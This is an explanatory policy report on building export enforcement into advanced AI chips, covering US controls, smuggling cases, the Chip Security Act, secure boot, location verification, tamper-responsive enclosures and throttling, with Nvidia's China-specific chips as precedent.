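# Anti-tamper protection and performance throttling for exported AI chips

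## Why export controls are being extended into the chip

Anti-tamper protection and performance throttling are two proposals for building export enforcement into advanced AI chips. Anti-tamper protection reveals, hinders or responds to interference with a chip. Throttling reversibly lowers a working chip's performance, which would make a smuggled chip less useful. The United States restricts exports of these chips, mainly to keep them from China, but large numbers have reached China anyway. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would require exported chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. It would have the government study the two stronger measures, anti-tamper protection and throttling, but would not require them.

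### Which chips the rules cover

The chips at issue are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and processors like them. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, and training or running a large AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The data-centre versions also have very fast memory and fast links to one another, so that thousands of them can work on a single model. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them can therefore be applied without affecting nearly all other electronics.

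The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. The two most important entries in its control list are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and other items that contain them (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). A chip or computer that falls under either entry, and therefore under the Chip Security Act, is a covered chip.

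The entries select chips by calculated processing performance, whatever their name or maker, so manufacturers can design chips to stay within the limits. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits, and it sold well in China until Commerce imposed a separate licence requirement on it in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

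The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the rules again when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which lets the Commerce Department skip much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters already needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They now also need one when they know that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a significant volume of computing power to such companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because the department sees a high risk of diversion there, though US-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet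 reporting conditions. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the department never enforced. Some sales to China remain possible, because since January 2026 the bureau has reviewed applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions for these sales as strict.

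### Why control weakens after the sale

A licence decision covers what is shipped, to whom and where. Once the servers arrive, the exporter and the government rely on documents and visits to learn what happens to them. The approved buyer can resell them, or may have been a front from the start. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for the company to control because it probably began with its "customer's customer's customer".

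Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, illustrate how hard it can be to track exported chips. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if no chips were smuggled, Nvidia needed several rounds of physical searches to locate one customer's hardware.

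Dummy servers can also mislead inspectors during visits. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US technology to China. The servers allegedly went through a company in Southeast Asia that hid the Chinese customers. The government's statement refers to "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors" (reposted by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). On 8 December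 prosecutors added a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They accuse him of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging their shipment to China. The charges contain no allegation that Nvidia took part.

Epoch AI estimated that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

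Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected smuggling. The second used the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market and the volume each one handled. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The interval is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light is unknown, and Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Many of the underlying allegations also remain unproven. In the Super Micro case, for instance, the original indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth of servers into China. The estimate is therefore good evidence that diversion is large, but its size is much less certain.

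It also leaves out Chinese companies' use of rented chips that stay abroad. Such rental was generally legal before the November rule, and a device that detects movement would not reveal it because the chips don't move.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Act's two tiers. The first requires covered chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. The second is a study of further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper protection and throttling, which the government could later make compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement,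 and it defines a mechanism broadly enough to include on-site audits. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by 9 December 2026 the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

### How a chip checks itself when it starts

Any technical mechanism of this kind has to run on a machine that belongs to someone else, possibly the smuggler. Its designers would build on security features that are already common in computers. Most of these do their work in the moments after the power comes on, before any customer's program runs. Details differ between products, but a simplified start-up goes like this:

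1. A small control processor on the chip runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon at the factory. This program and the keys it uses form the **root of trust**. Every later check relies on it, and nothing earlier exists that could check it.
2. The program reads the **one-time fuses**, tiny elements that the manufacturer can alter once and never restore. Their pattern stores facts that must not change, such as the chip's identity and the means of recognising the manufacturer's signature.
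3. The program loads the **firmware**, the low-level software that operates the chip's own machinery, including its power use and clock speed. Firmware sits in rewritable memory so that the manufacturer can update it, which means that an owner could try to replace it. The manufacturer therefore signs each release with a **signing key**, a secret number that it keeps to itself. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone has changed the firmware, the check fails and the chip will not run it. This is **secure boot**.
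4. An old release still has a valid signature, even when it contains a flaw that the manufacturer has since repaired. **Rollback protection** deals with this. The chip compares the release's version number with a minimum recorded in its fuses and rejects anything older. After an important repair, an update can set another fuse and so raise the minimum for good.
5. Once it is running, the chip can describe its state to an outsider through **attestation**. It computes a short fingerprint of each piece of firmware that it has loaded and signs the list with a private key of its own. The outsider supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

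This sketch uses two secret keys, the manufacturer's signing key and the chip's private key. Someone who stole the signing key could write firmware that every chip relying on it would accept. If the manufacturer gave each chip its own private key, extracting one would let an attacker impersonate only that chip.

Secure boot also cannot catch programming mistakes in genuine firmware, because it checks only that the firmware came from the manufacturer and has not been altered since. Designers can reduce the danger these mistakes pose to the keys by putting the keys in a separate module that does little except encrypt, decrypt and sign. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such modules are small enough to examine closely, but that a module will still produce a valid signature for a wrong reading it receives from elsewhere on the chip.

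### What location verification leaves undone

Location verification, the most discussed candidate for the Act's first tier, uses the chip's private key much as attestation does. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time, *t*. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, *c*, so the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Using several servers can narrow the area.

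Signals on real networks travel more slowly and less directly than light in a straight line, so practical schemes often convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds. This makes the estimate tighter but easier to falsify. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private fibre line or a satellite link could return answers faster than typical speeds allow, making the chip seem nearer than it is. Delaying answers helps a smuggler less, because a regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there.

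The method is cheap by the industry's standards. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, compared with more than $500 million to design a leading chip. But the same paper notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that large operators seldom run every chip they own. A chip that does not respond may therefore be in a Chinese data centre or in storage.

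An owner who can extract a chip's private key has a better way to defeat location verification than manipulating delays. The owner can copy the key to a second device in an approved country, which then answers every challenge correctly and on time while the original chip runs in China. Location verification does nothing to prevent key extraction, so it depends on anti-tamper protection.

Even if the key stays secret and the check correctly shows that a chip has left Malaysia for China, the chip keeps working at full speed. Investigators can question the exporter, and the government can block the buyer's next order. The prospect of being caught may deter middlemen, but the final customer may be beyond the reach of US law, in a country where selling such chips is legal. A throttle would slow the chip itself, if engineers could build one that the customer could not remove.

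## What anti-tamper protection means and how it is built

Anti-tamper protection safeguards the mechanisms that enforce export rules, such as location checks and throttles, but does not enforce the rules itself. These mechanisms have to keep working inside a machine whose owner can open it, probe it and vary its voltage for months with nobody watching.

### Evidence, resistance and response

A **tamper-evident** measure leaves a lasting mark of interference that an inspector can find. A **tamper-resistant** measure makes interference slow, costly or likely to destroy the chip. A **tamper-responsive** measure detects interference and responds, for example by erasing keys or preventing the chip from starting. O'Gara and colleagues also define "tamper-proof" as protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat. Under this definition, a claim that a chip is tamper-proof must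 specify who might attack it.

Suppose thieves take a server with eight GPUs from a warehouse in Malaysia to a workshop in China, where they hope to copy the GPUs' private keys. If the only protection is a numbered seal across the lid, they cut it and start work. The broken seal proves that someone opened the server, but no US inspector will visit the workshop to see it.

If the manufacturer has instead embedded each chip in a hard resin, the thieves have to grind or dissolve the resin without damaging the silicon. They will probably ruin a few chips while they learn, but they can try again on the next one, and each success makes the next easier.

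A key-erasing sensor under the lid protects the server better. When the thieves open the server, a small circuit erases the keys before anyone can reach them. If the eight GPUs need those keys to start, they won't run.

But the thieves could also leave the lid shut, plug the server in and train models on it. The seal and the resin would stay intact, the sensor would detect nothing, and the server would work normally, because moving a machine is not tampering with it. Anti-tamper protection is therefore useful against diversion only when combined with something an owner would have to open the machine to defeat, such as a location check or a throttle.

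How strong the protection has to be depends partly on whether the owner minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a tamper-protected processor that would let AI developers prove how they have used their chips. They argue that tamper evidence can deter an owner who wants to cheat in secret, but not one who is willing to cheat openly. They want tampering by the second kind of owner to permanently disable the chip. A data-centre company in Singapore that hopes to buy next year's chips has good reason to worry about leaving evidence of tampering, but a company in China that bought its chips from smugglers has much less.

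### Where the protection can sit

A designer can draw the protected boundary of an AI accelerator around the die, the package, the circuit board or the server. The die is the piece of silicon that contains the processor. The package holds the die and several stacks of fast memory on a shared base. The circuit board holds the package, along with parts that regulate its power and store its firmware. A server contains one or more of these boards.

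| Boundary | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Cooling | Repair and resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Keys and signals that never leave the silicon | Memory, power supply, links to other chips | Little change, unless a layer covers the die | Owners can still swap and sell boards and servers |
| Package | Also the connections between processor and memory | Power supply, stored firmware, everything else on the board | Heat has to pass through any added layer | Little change, since few owners can repair a package anyway |
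| Circuit board | Also the power regulators and firmware storage | Cables and links that leave the board | The cover has to fit around the heatsink or cold plate | Only an authorised workshop can open and re-arm it; a buyer needs proof that the cover is sound |
| Server enclosure | Everything in the box, including links between its GPUs | Network and power cables outside the box | Air or liquid has to cross the protected wall | Routine repairs need authorised access; owners can sell whole servers but not parts |

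A small boundary gives an attacker less to work on. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are much harder to modify if they stay within the main chip, though they think a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface. Development time and cost are reasons to put the boundary further out. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, write that chips take so long and cost so much to develop that manufacturers typically don't build strong protection into every chip in a device. Devices that need more security therefore get an enclosure around the whole assembly.

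If the boundary covers only the chip, an owner may be able to take the rest of the device apart and rebuild it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Component pairing is one defence: parts check one another's identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Pairing would also block a legitimate repair with a salvaged part, unless the manufacturer approved the new combination.

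Cooling is probably the hardest problem for an outer enclosure. A small device that stores a bank's keys can sit in a closed box, but an AI chip produces hundreds of watts of heat that have to be removed. The chip also needs very fast connections to other chips nearby. Coolant and cables therefore have to pass through the enclosure wall, and each opening is a possible way in for a probe. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and connections as unsolved difficulties.

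An enclosure that keeps out smugglers also keeps out technicians, who are needed because parts fail regularly in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or arranging the cluster so that it tolerates some failed hardware. They guess that customers would accept an increase in data-centre costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level support. These figures are not estimates of what an enclosure would cost.

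### How a tamper-responsive enclosure works

Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive devices for decades, mainly as hardware security modules, the specialised computers in which banks and other organisations keep their most important keys. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018), in *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce the process to detection, alarm and reaction. In more detail, a typical design works like this:

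1. The manufacturer lines the enclosure with a mesh of fine conductive tracks. They lie so close together that a drill would have to cut one or press two together. Other sensors can watch for attacks that avoid the mesh. CCC's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), a talk at a camp run by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, covered commercial modules with carbon meshes, light detectors and temperature sensors. A light detector reacts when someone lets light into a dark box. A temperature sensor can catch an attacker who chills the memory so that it keeps its contents for longer after losing power.
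2. Once the enclosure is closed, a monitoring circuit measures electrical properties of the mesh, such as its resistance. These readings are the baseline, *r*₀.
3. The circuit keeps measuring and compares each new reading, *r*, with the baseline. Readings drift a little with temperature and age, so the designer has to allow some difference. The alarm goes off when |*r* − *r*₀| exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches finer drills but also produces more false alarms.
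4. The alarm makes the circuit erase the keys. Many designs keep them in memory that goes blank without power, so the circuit can overwrite them and then cut the supply. An attacker who disconnects the battery erases the keys too.
5. At the next start-up the chip needs one of the missing keys, for example to decrypt its firmware. It cannot continue, and stops.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative to a mesh that sends radio waves around the inside of an enclosure and senses how they reflect. Opening the enclosure or inserting a tool would probably change the reflections. They also suggest that several detectors could monitor one another, so that an attacker could not study and disable them one at a time.

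The last step is harder for an AI chip than for a bank's security module. Erasing the module's keys removes most of its value to a thief, but a smuggler wants the chip's processor, and erasing a key does not damage it. O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is easier than destroying a function. The designer therefore has to make the processor depend on information that the alarm can delete.

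Deleting an ordinary start-up key disables the chip only if the owner cannot bypass the start-up check. A stronger method is to delete the calibration constants that the chip needs to communicate with other components, or to blow the fuses that store them. Another is to build part of the chip from reconfigurable logic, which consists of circuits whose function depends on a stored file, and then delete that file.

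O'Gara and colleagues also list ways to destroy the silicon itself. An electrical charge could ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a fast-burning powder, on the die. Other proposals use acid, high voltage or a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip. Data-centre operators would probably not want thousands of chips coated in an incendiary, especially since a false alarm could destroy a very expensive part. Deleting calibration data would disable the chip with much less danger to everything around it.

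### Keeping watch while the chip is in transit

An active sensor works only while it has power. New chips spend days or weeks unplugged in aircraft, lorries and warehouses, and diversion often happens at this stage. If the monitoring circuit is off, a smuggler can open the enclosure, make changes and close it again before the first start-up.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* describes a battery-backed circuit inside the enclosure as the normal way to monitor for tampering, and attributes some of the reluctance to adopt the technology to the drawbacks of batteries. According to Immler and colleagues, batteries are heavy and bulky, can run out, and work only between 10 and 35 degrees Celsius. A container on a tropical dockside could easily get hotter than that.

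If a chip stays usable after its battery runs flat, a smuggler can wait for the battery to die. But if the loss of power counts as an attack, a shipment held up in customs could arrive unusable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk. Shippers could supply continuous power, much as they keep frozen goods cold. A large battery outside the protected boundary could support a smaller one inside it, and removing the large one would trigger a response only after a delay long enough for maintenance. A capacitor could hold enough energy to complete the erasure if the last battery failed suddenly.

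A **physical unclonable function**, or PUF, could remove the need for a battery. It uses small, uncontrolled manufacturing differences between enclosures. The manufacturer measures these differences across the finished mesh, turns the measurements into a key and encrypts the chip's critical information with it. The key does not need to be stored, because the chip measures its enclosure again and rebuilds the key each time it powers on. If someone has drilled through the mesh since the last start, the changed measurements produce the wrong key and the information stays encrypted. After a successful start, the same circuit actively monitors for attacks and deletes the rebuilt key if it detects one.

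This solves the shipping problem, but the measurements still have to tolerate heat, vibration and aging. An intact chip will fail to start after a rough journey if the tolerance is too tight, while too loose a tolerance may let a careful attacker make a small hole without changing the key. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a working approach for circuit boards that hold several chips, but adapting it to a liquid-cooled AI server would be harder.

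### AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, has now put a tamper-responsive layer inside the package of a commercial processor. Its press release of 12 November 2026, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, announced three Versal "TR" devices. "TR" stands for tamper-resistant, but the devices are also tamper-responsive under the definitions above.

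In AMD's design, each device has a second die, full of sensors, bonded to the back of the main one. It covers the entire back surface and detects physical attacks, and the device will not start if someone has tampered with the second die or removed it. The back needs protection because silicon lets some infrared light through, so an attacker who exposes it can use laboratory equipment to observe the circuits at work. Other detectors pick up glitches, which are brief disturbances to the power supply that can make a chip skip a security check. They can detect glitches on two supply lines at the same time.

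Older AMD chips rely on external protection. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, a notice about an attack on its 7-Series chips, AMD says it did not design the chips' protections to withstand an attacker with unrestricted access to the back of the die. It advises customers who face such attackers to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or a protective coating or resin over the chip. Many organisations now assemble such defences themselves from enclosures, special chips and other parts, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). AMD hopes to sell them a single device instead, mainly for defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology.

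AMD considers a bonded sensor die practical enough to sell in its Versal devices, but that doesn't establish that the same layer would work on a large AI accelerator. Versal devices combine general-purpose processors, AI circuits and reconfigurable logic for use inside other equipment. AMD rates the new ones at up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's headline figure for the H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

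The chips also differ greatly in size. AMD (2026) sells chips from the related Versal Prime family in packages as small as 529 square millimetres, while the H100's main die alone covers 814 square millimetres, excluding the memory around it. The H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and newer accelerators draw more. Most of that heat leaves through the back of the die, the surface that AMD's protection layer covers. An accelerator with such a layer would have to shed its heat through a second piece of silicon or run more slowly to stay cool.

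The timing is also uncertain. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Independent laboratories cannot test AMD's claims until they have the chips.

### Precedents in cryptography and arms sales

The US government already has a scale for measuring physical protection. FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2019, sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store keys and encrypt data. For hardware, its four levels run roughly as follows:

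- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure, with circuits that erase secret keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys at once. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

O'Gara and colleagues propose similar standards for AI hardware, based on Levels 3 and 4. They would add requirements for high-performance chips and for side channels, which are accidental signals, such as changes in power use, that an attacker can use to infer a secret. The Commerce Department could then require chips to meet a specific standard, and laboratories could test them against it.

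The owner of a cryptographic module normally wants its protection to work. A bank, for example, keeps its module in a guarded room, backs up the keys and wants the alarm to go off if an intruder tampers with it. AMD likewise defines anti-tamper measures as protection for its customers' intellectual property against cloning and reverse engineering. In export enforcement, however, the owner may be the attacker, with unlimited private access and no wish to report a fault. Passing Level 4 tests would show that a device protects its keys well, but not that its processor is useless without them.

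Arms sales are a closer match, because the protected equipment goes to a foreign owner who may want to take it apart. The US Defense Department requires weapons programmes to identify their critical technology and consider anti-tamper measures for it, both in weapons for US forces and in export versions. These measures are meant to stop a buyer, or an enemy who captures the weapon, from copying it or working out how to counter it.

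The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the early results in *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004). The programmes it contacted had incurred or expected higher costs, and some had fallen behind schedule. Protection was especially hard to add to weapons already in design or production, and one programme settled for a less secure alternative.

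Congress later created a pilot programme, now called Defense Exportability Features, to pay for anti-tamper protection earlier in a weapon's development. At first, companies that expected to profit from exports had to pay at least half the cost. Chip designers face a similar timing problem, because nobody can add a sensor die to a processor after it leaves the factory. Cost-sharing might also suit chip companies that want access to foreign markets.

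The comparison is limited because a country that buys an American fighter jet is supposed to fly it, and the anti-tamper measures protect only the secrets inside. With a smuggled AI chip, the US government wants to prevent the use itself. Both precedents therefore support the idea that hardware can protect a secret from someone who physically possesses the device, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop an uncooperative owner from using the device.

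### Starting with seals and inspections

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes introducing protection in stages so that enforcement could begin before a perfect chip exists. The plan starts with firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. The updates would link a chip's operation to a digital licence that reflected the terms of its export licence. Next, manufacturers would make the chips tamper-evident, which CNAS considers sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would have stronger hardware protection and so need fewer visits.

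The plan centres on a security module, a small protected component on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence, and would stop the chip from operating if either was missing. Requiring current firmware would also force owners to install fixes when researchers found a flaw. CNAS judged in 2024 that existing AI chips had some of the necessary parts, and that the main technical difficulty was protecting them physically.

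Tamper evidence is useful partly because inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 exported chips are missing, replaced or opened. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance of missing every bad one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, they need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. A smuggler might therefore hide a few chips from random checks, but would struggle to hide thousands.

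The calculation assumes that inspectors know which chips exist, that the owner must produce any chips they select, and that they can recognise a fake. Nvidia's trouble in finding Megaspeed's chips, and the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, suggest that none of this is easy. CNAS accepts that its plan would need a system for tracking who owns each chip. A good seal would help inspectors tell a real server from a dummy, but only if they had a reliable list of what should be there.

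Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also favours tamper evidence over trying to make chips completely tamper-proof. He compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which check that countries have not diverted nuclear material. Ansari rates physical inspections as ready to use now, while most of the hardware for automatic enforcement still needs research and development. He warns that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously. The nuclear comparison works best for approved buyers who have agreed to inspections as a condition of sale, and offers little help with chips that have already reached owners who never agreed to them.

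The later stages would take years. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding such changes to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began in January 2027, protected chips would take over that work between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Until then, enforcement would depend largely on firmware, seals and inspections, and chips smuggled before the change would remain unprotected.

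## Fixed limits, throttles and off-switches

The phrase "functionality throttling" covers both how much function a chip loses and what triggers the loss, such as a failed location check or an expired licence. These two design choices are largely independent, because the same expired licence could slow a chip by a tenth, slow it by nine-tenths or stop it.

### Three ways to reduce what a chip can do

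A **fixed limit** is a permanent reduction in a chip's capability that the manufacturer sets when it makes the chip. A **throttle** lowers a working chip's performance by degrees and can later restore it. An **off-switch**, which critics call a kill switch, stops a chip from working at all. An off-switch can be reversible, such as one that lets the chip run again once it receives a new licence, or permanent, such as an alarm that deletes calibration data the chip needs.

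*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) makes much the same distinction between static caps, full shutdowns and continuous throttling, and proposes a throttle in the GPU's memory system.

| | Reversibility | Harm from a mistake | Value left to a smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | None; the owner has to buy a different chip | Nothing can activate later by mistake, but every lawful user of that model has the limit too | Whatever the manufacturer left in the chip, which can be a lot |
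| Throttle | Whoever controls the mechanism can restore full speed | Work slows but continues | Depends on how deep the cut is and which tasks it affects |
| Off-switch | Depends on the design | Work stops, possibly across a whole data centre | Spare parts, unless someone defeats the switch |

Fixed limits work poorly against diversion. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 chips to an approved data centre in Malaysia, and smugglers later move 500 of them to China. The manufacturer doesn't know in advance which 500 will be smuggled, so a fixed limit would have to slow all 10,000. A throttle or an off-switch could affect only the 500, if it could reliably detect that they had moved.

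Throttling a chip by mistake can be more disruptive than switching it off. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips in step, so all of them wait for the slowest. An error that halved the speed of one chip could slow the entire run until an engineer found it. If the chip switched off instead, the run would crash, but the operator would notice at once and could restart it with a spare. The throttle's advantage is much clearer when an error affects every chip in a building, because the owner can keep urgent work going while someone corrects the error.

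A slowed chip's value to a smuggler depends on what else the customer can buy. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the processing power of Nvidia's H200 about 32 per cent above that of the best Chinese chip at the time, Huawei's Ascend 910C. A throttle would have had to slow the H200 by about a quarter to bring it level with the 910C. Even then, the H200 would probably have found buyers, because Chinese factories could not make nearly enough chips to meet demand.

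### Borderline cases

A chip slowed by 99 per cent is throttled rather than switched off, because it still runs and can return to full speed. The difference would hardly matter to a smuggler, who would need a hundred such chips to do the work of one at full speed. It might matter to a lawful owner, because even a very slow chip can save work, report a fault and receive a correction. Still, critics have some reason to call a throttle this deep a kill switch. A rule that allowed throttling without a maximum reduction would allow something very close to an off-switch.

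A chip might run graphics at normal speed but AI work slowly. The slowdown is a fixed limit if the manufacturer made it permanent, and a throttle if the chip can return to full speed. Either way, a single percentage would describe the slowdown poorly because its size depends on the task.

An off-switch can also act as a throttle over time. If a chip stops once it has done its permitted amount of work, and the authority allows only enough for one hour in ten, its average output falls by 90 per cent. The chip works normally until it stops, which is fine for a training run that can wait but useless for a service that has to answer customers all day.

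In the hardest cases, how to classify a limit depends on who can reverse it. Two chips may leave the factory equally slow, one because the manufacturer has permanently disabled some circuits and the other because its signed firmware restricts its speed. The manufacturer could restore the second chip's speed with new firmware, so its limit is a throttle that starts switched on. An attacker could also try to remove that limit, since the full-speed circuits are still there.

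### Nvidia's reduced export models

The best-known fixed limits are in the chips that Nvidia designed for China. The October 2022 export rules applied to powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links ran below that speed (Fortune, 2023). The A800 was much like the A100, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit (Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, November 2022).

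The H800 was a version of the H100, the most powerful chip in Nvidia's next generation, Hopper. After the US government tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover both the A800 and the H800, Nvidia produced the H20, which has a fast link but far less computing power.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
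| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

(The figures for calculations leave out a shortcut for data with many zeros, which doubles Nvidia's headline number for the H100.)

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how a buyer can work around a slow link. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company adapted. During training it avoided tensor parallelism, a method that splits each layer of a model across several GPUs and so needs constant communication between them. It also overlapped calculations with data transfers, so that the GPUs spent less time waiting. Each server of eight GPUs had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. These measures reduced the effect of the limit without removing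 it, and the owner of a throttled chip could try the same thing.

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, but for some work it is the faster chip. A chip's speed has two ceilings. One is the number of calculations it can do per second, *F*. The other is how quickly memory can supply the data, which equals the memory bandwidth, *B*, times the number of calculations the program does on each byte, *I*. The best possible speed is the lower of the two:

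speed = min(*F*, *B* × *I*)

Liu (2026) calculated in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that a large DeepSeek-style model does about 11 calculations per byte read from memory when it is writing replies to 64 users at once. The H20's memory can supply 4.0 trillion bytes a second, enough for 44 trillion calculations, while the H100's can support only about 37 trillion. Both numbers are far below what the chips' processors can do, so memory sets the limit and the H20 should be about 19 per cent faster. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar figure, with the H20's peak output 20 per cent higher than the H100's on some of this work.

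The result reverses when the model reads a long prompt, because it can process many words together and so do far more calculations on each byte. Training is similar. Above roughly 590 calculations per byte, processing power limits both chips, and the H20 runs at 15 per cent of the H100's speed.

Chinese companies still wanted the H20 despite the 85 per cent cut in its computing power. In 2025 IFP put pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion, or about $12,000 each. A throttle that slowed only a smuggled chip's calculations might likewise leave it just as attractive for running trained models.

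The export models are much weaker evidence of whether an owner could remove a limit. Nvidia's assurance about the A800 was a seller's claim about its own product, and buyers who wanted more speed could look for smuggled A100s instead of modifying an A800. A800 buyers also knew the chip was limited. A company that pays a smuggler for a full-speed H100 and receives a throttled one has a stronger reason to attack the mechanism.

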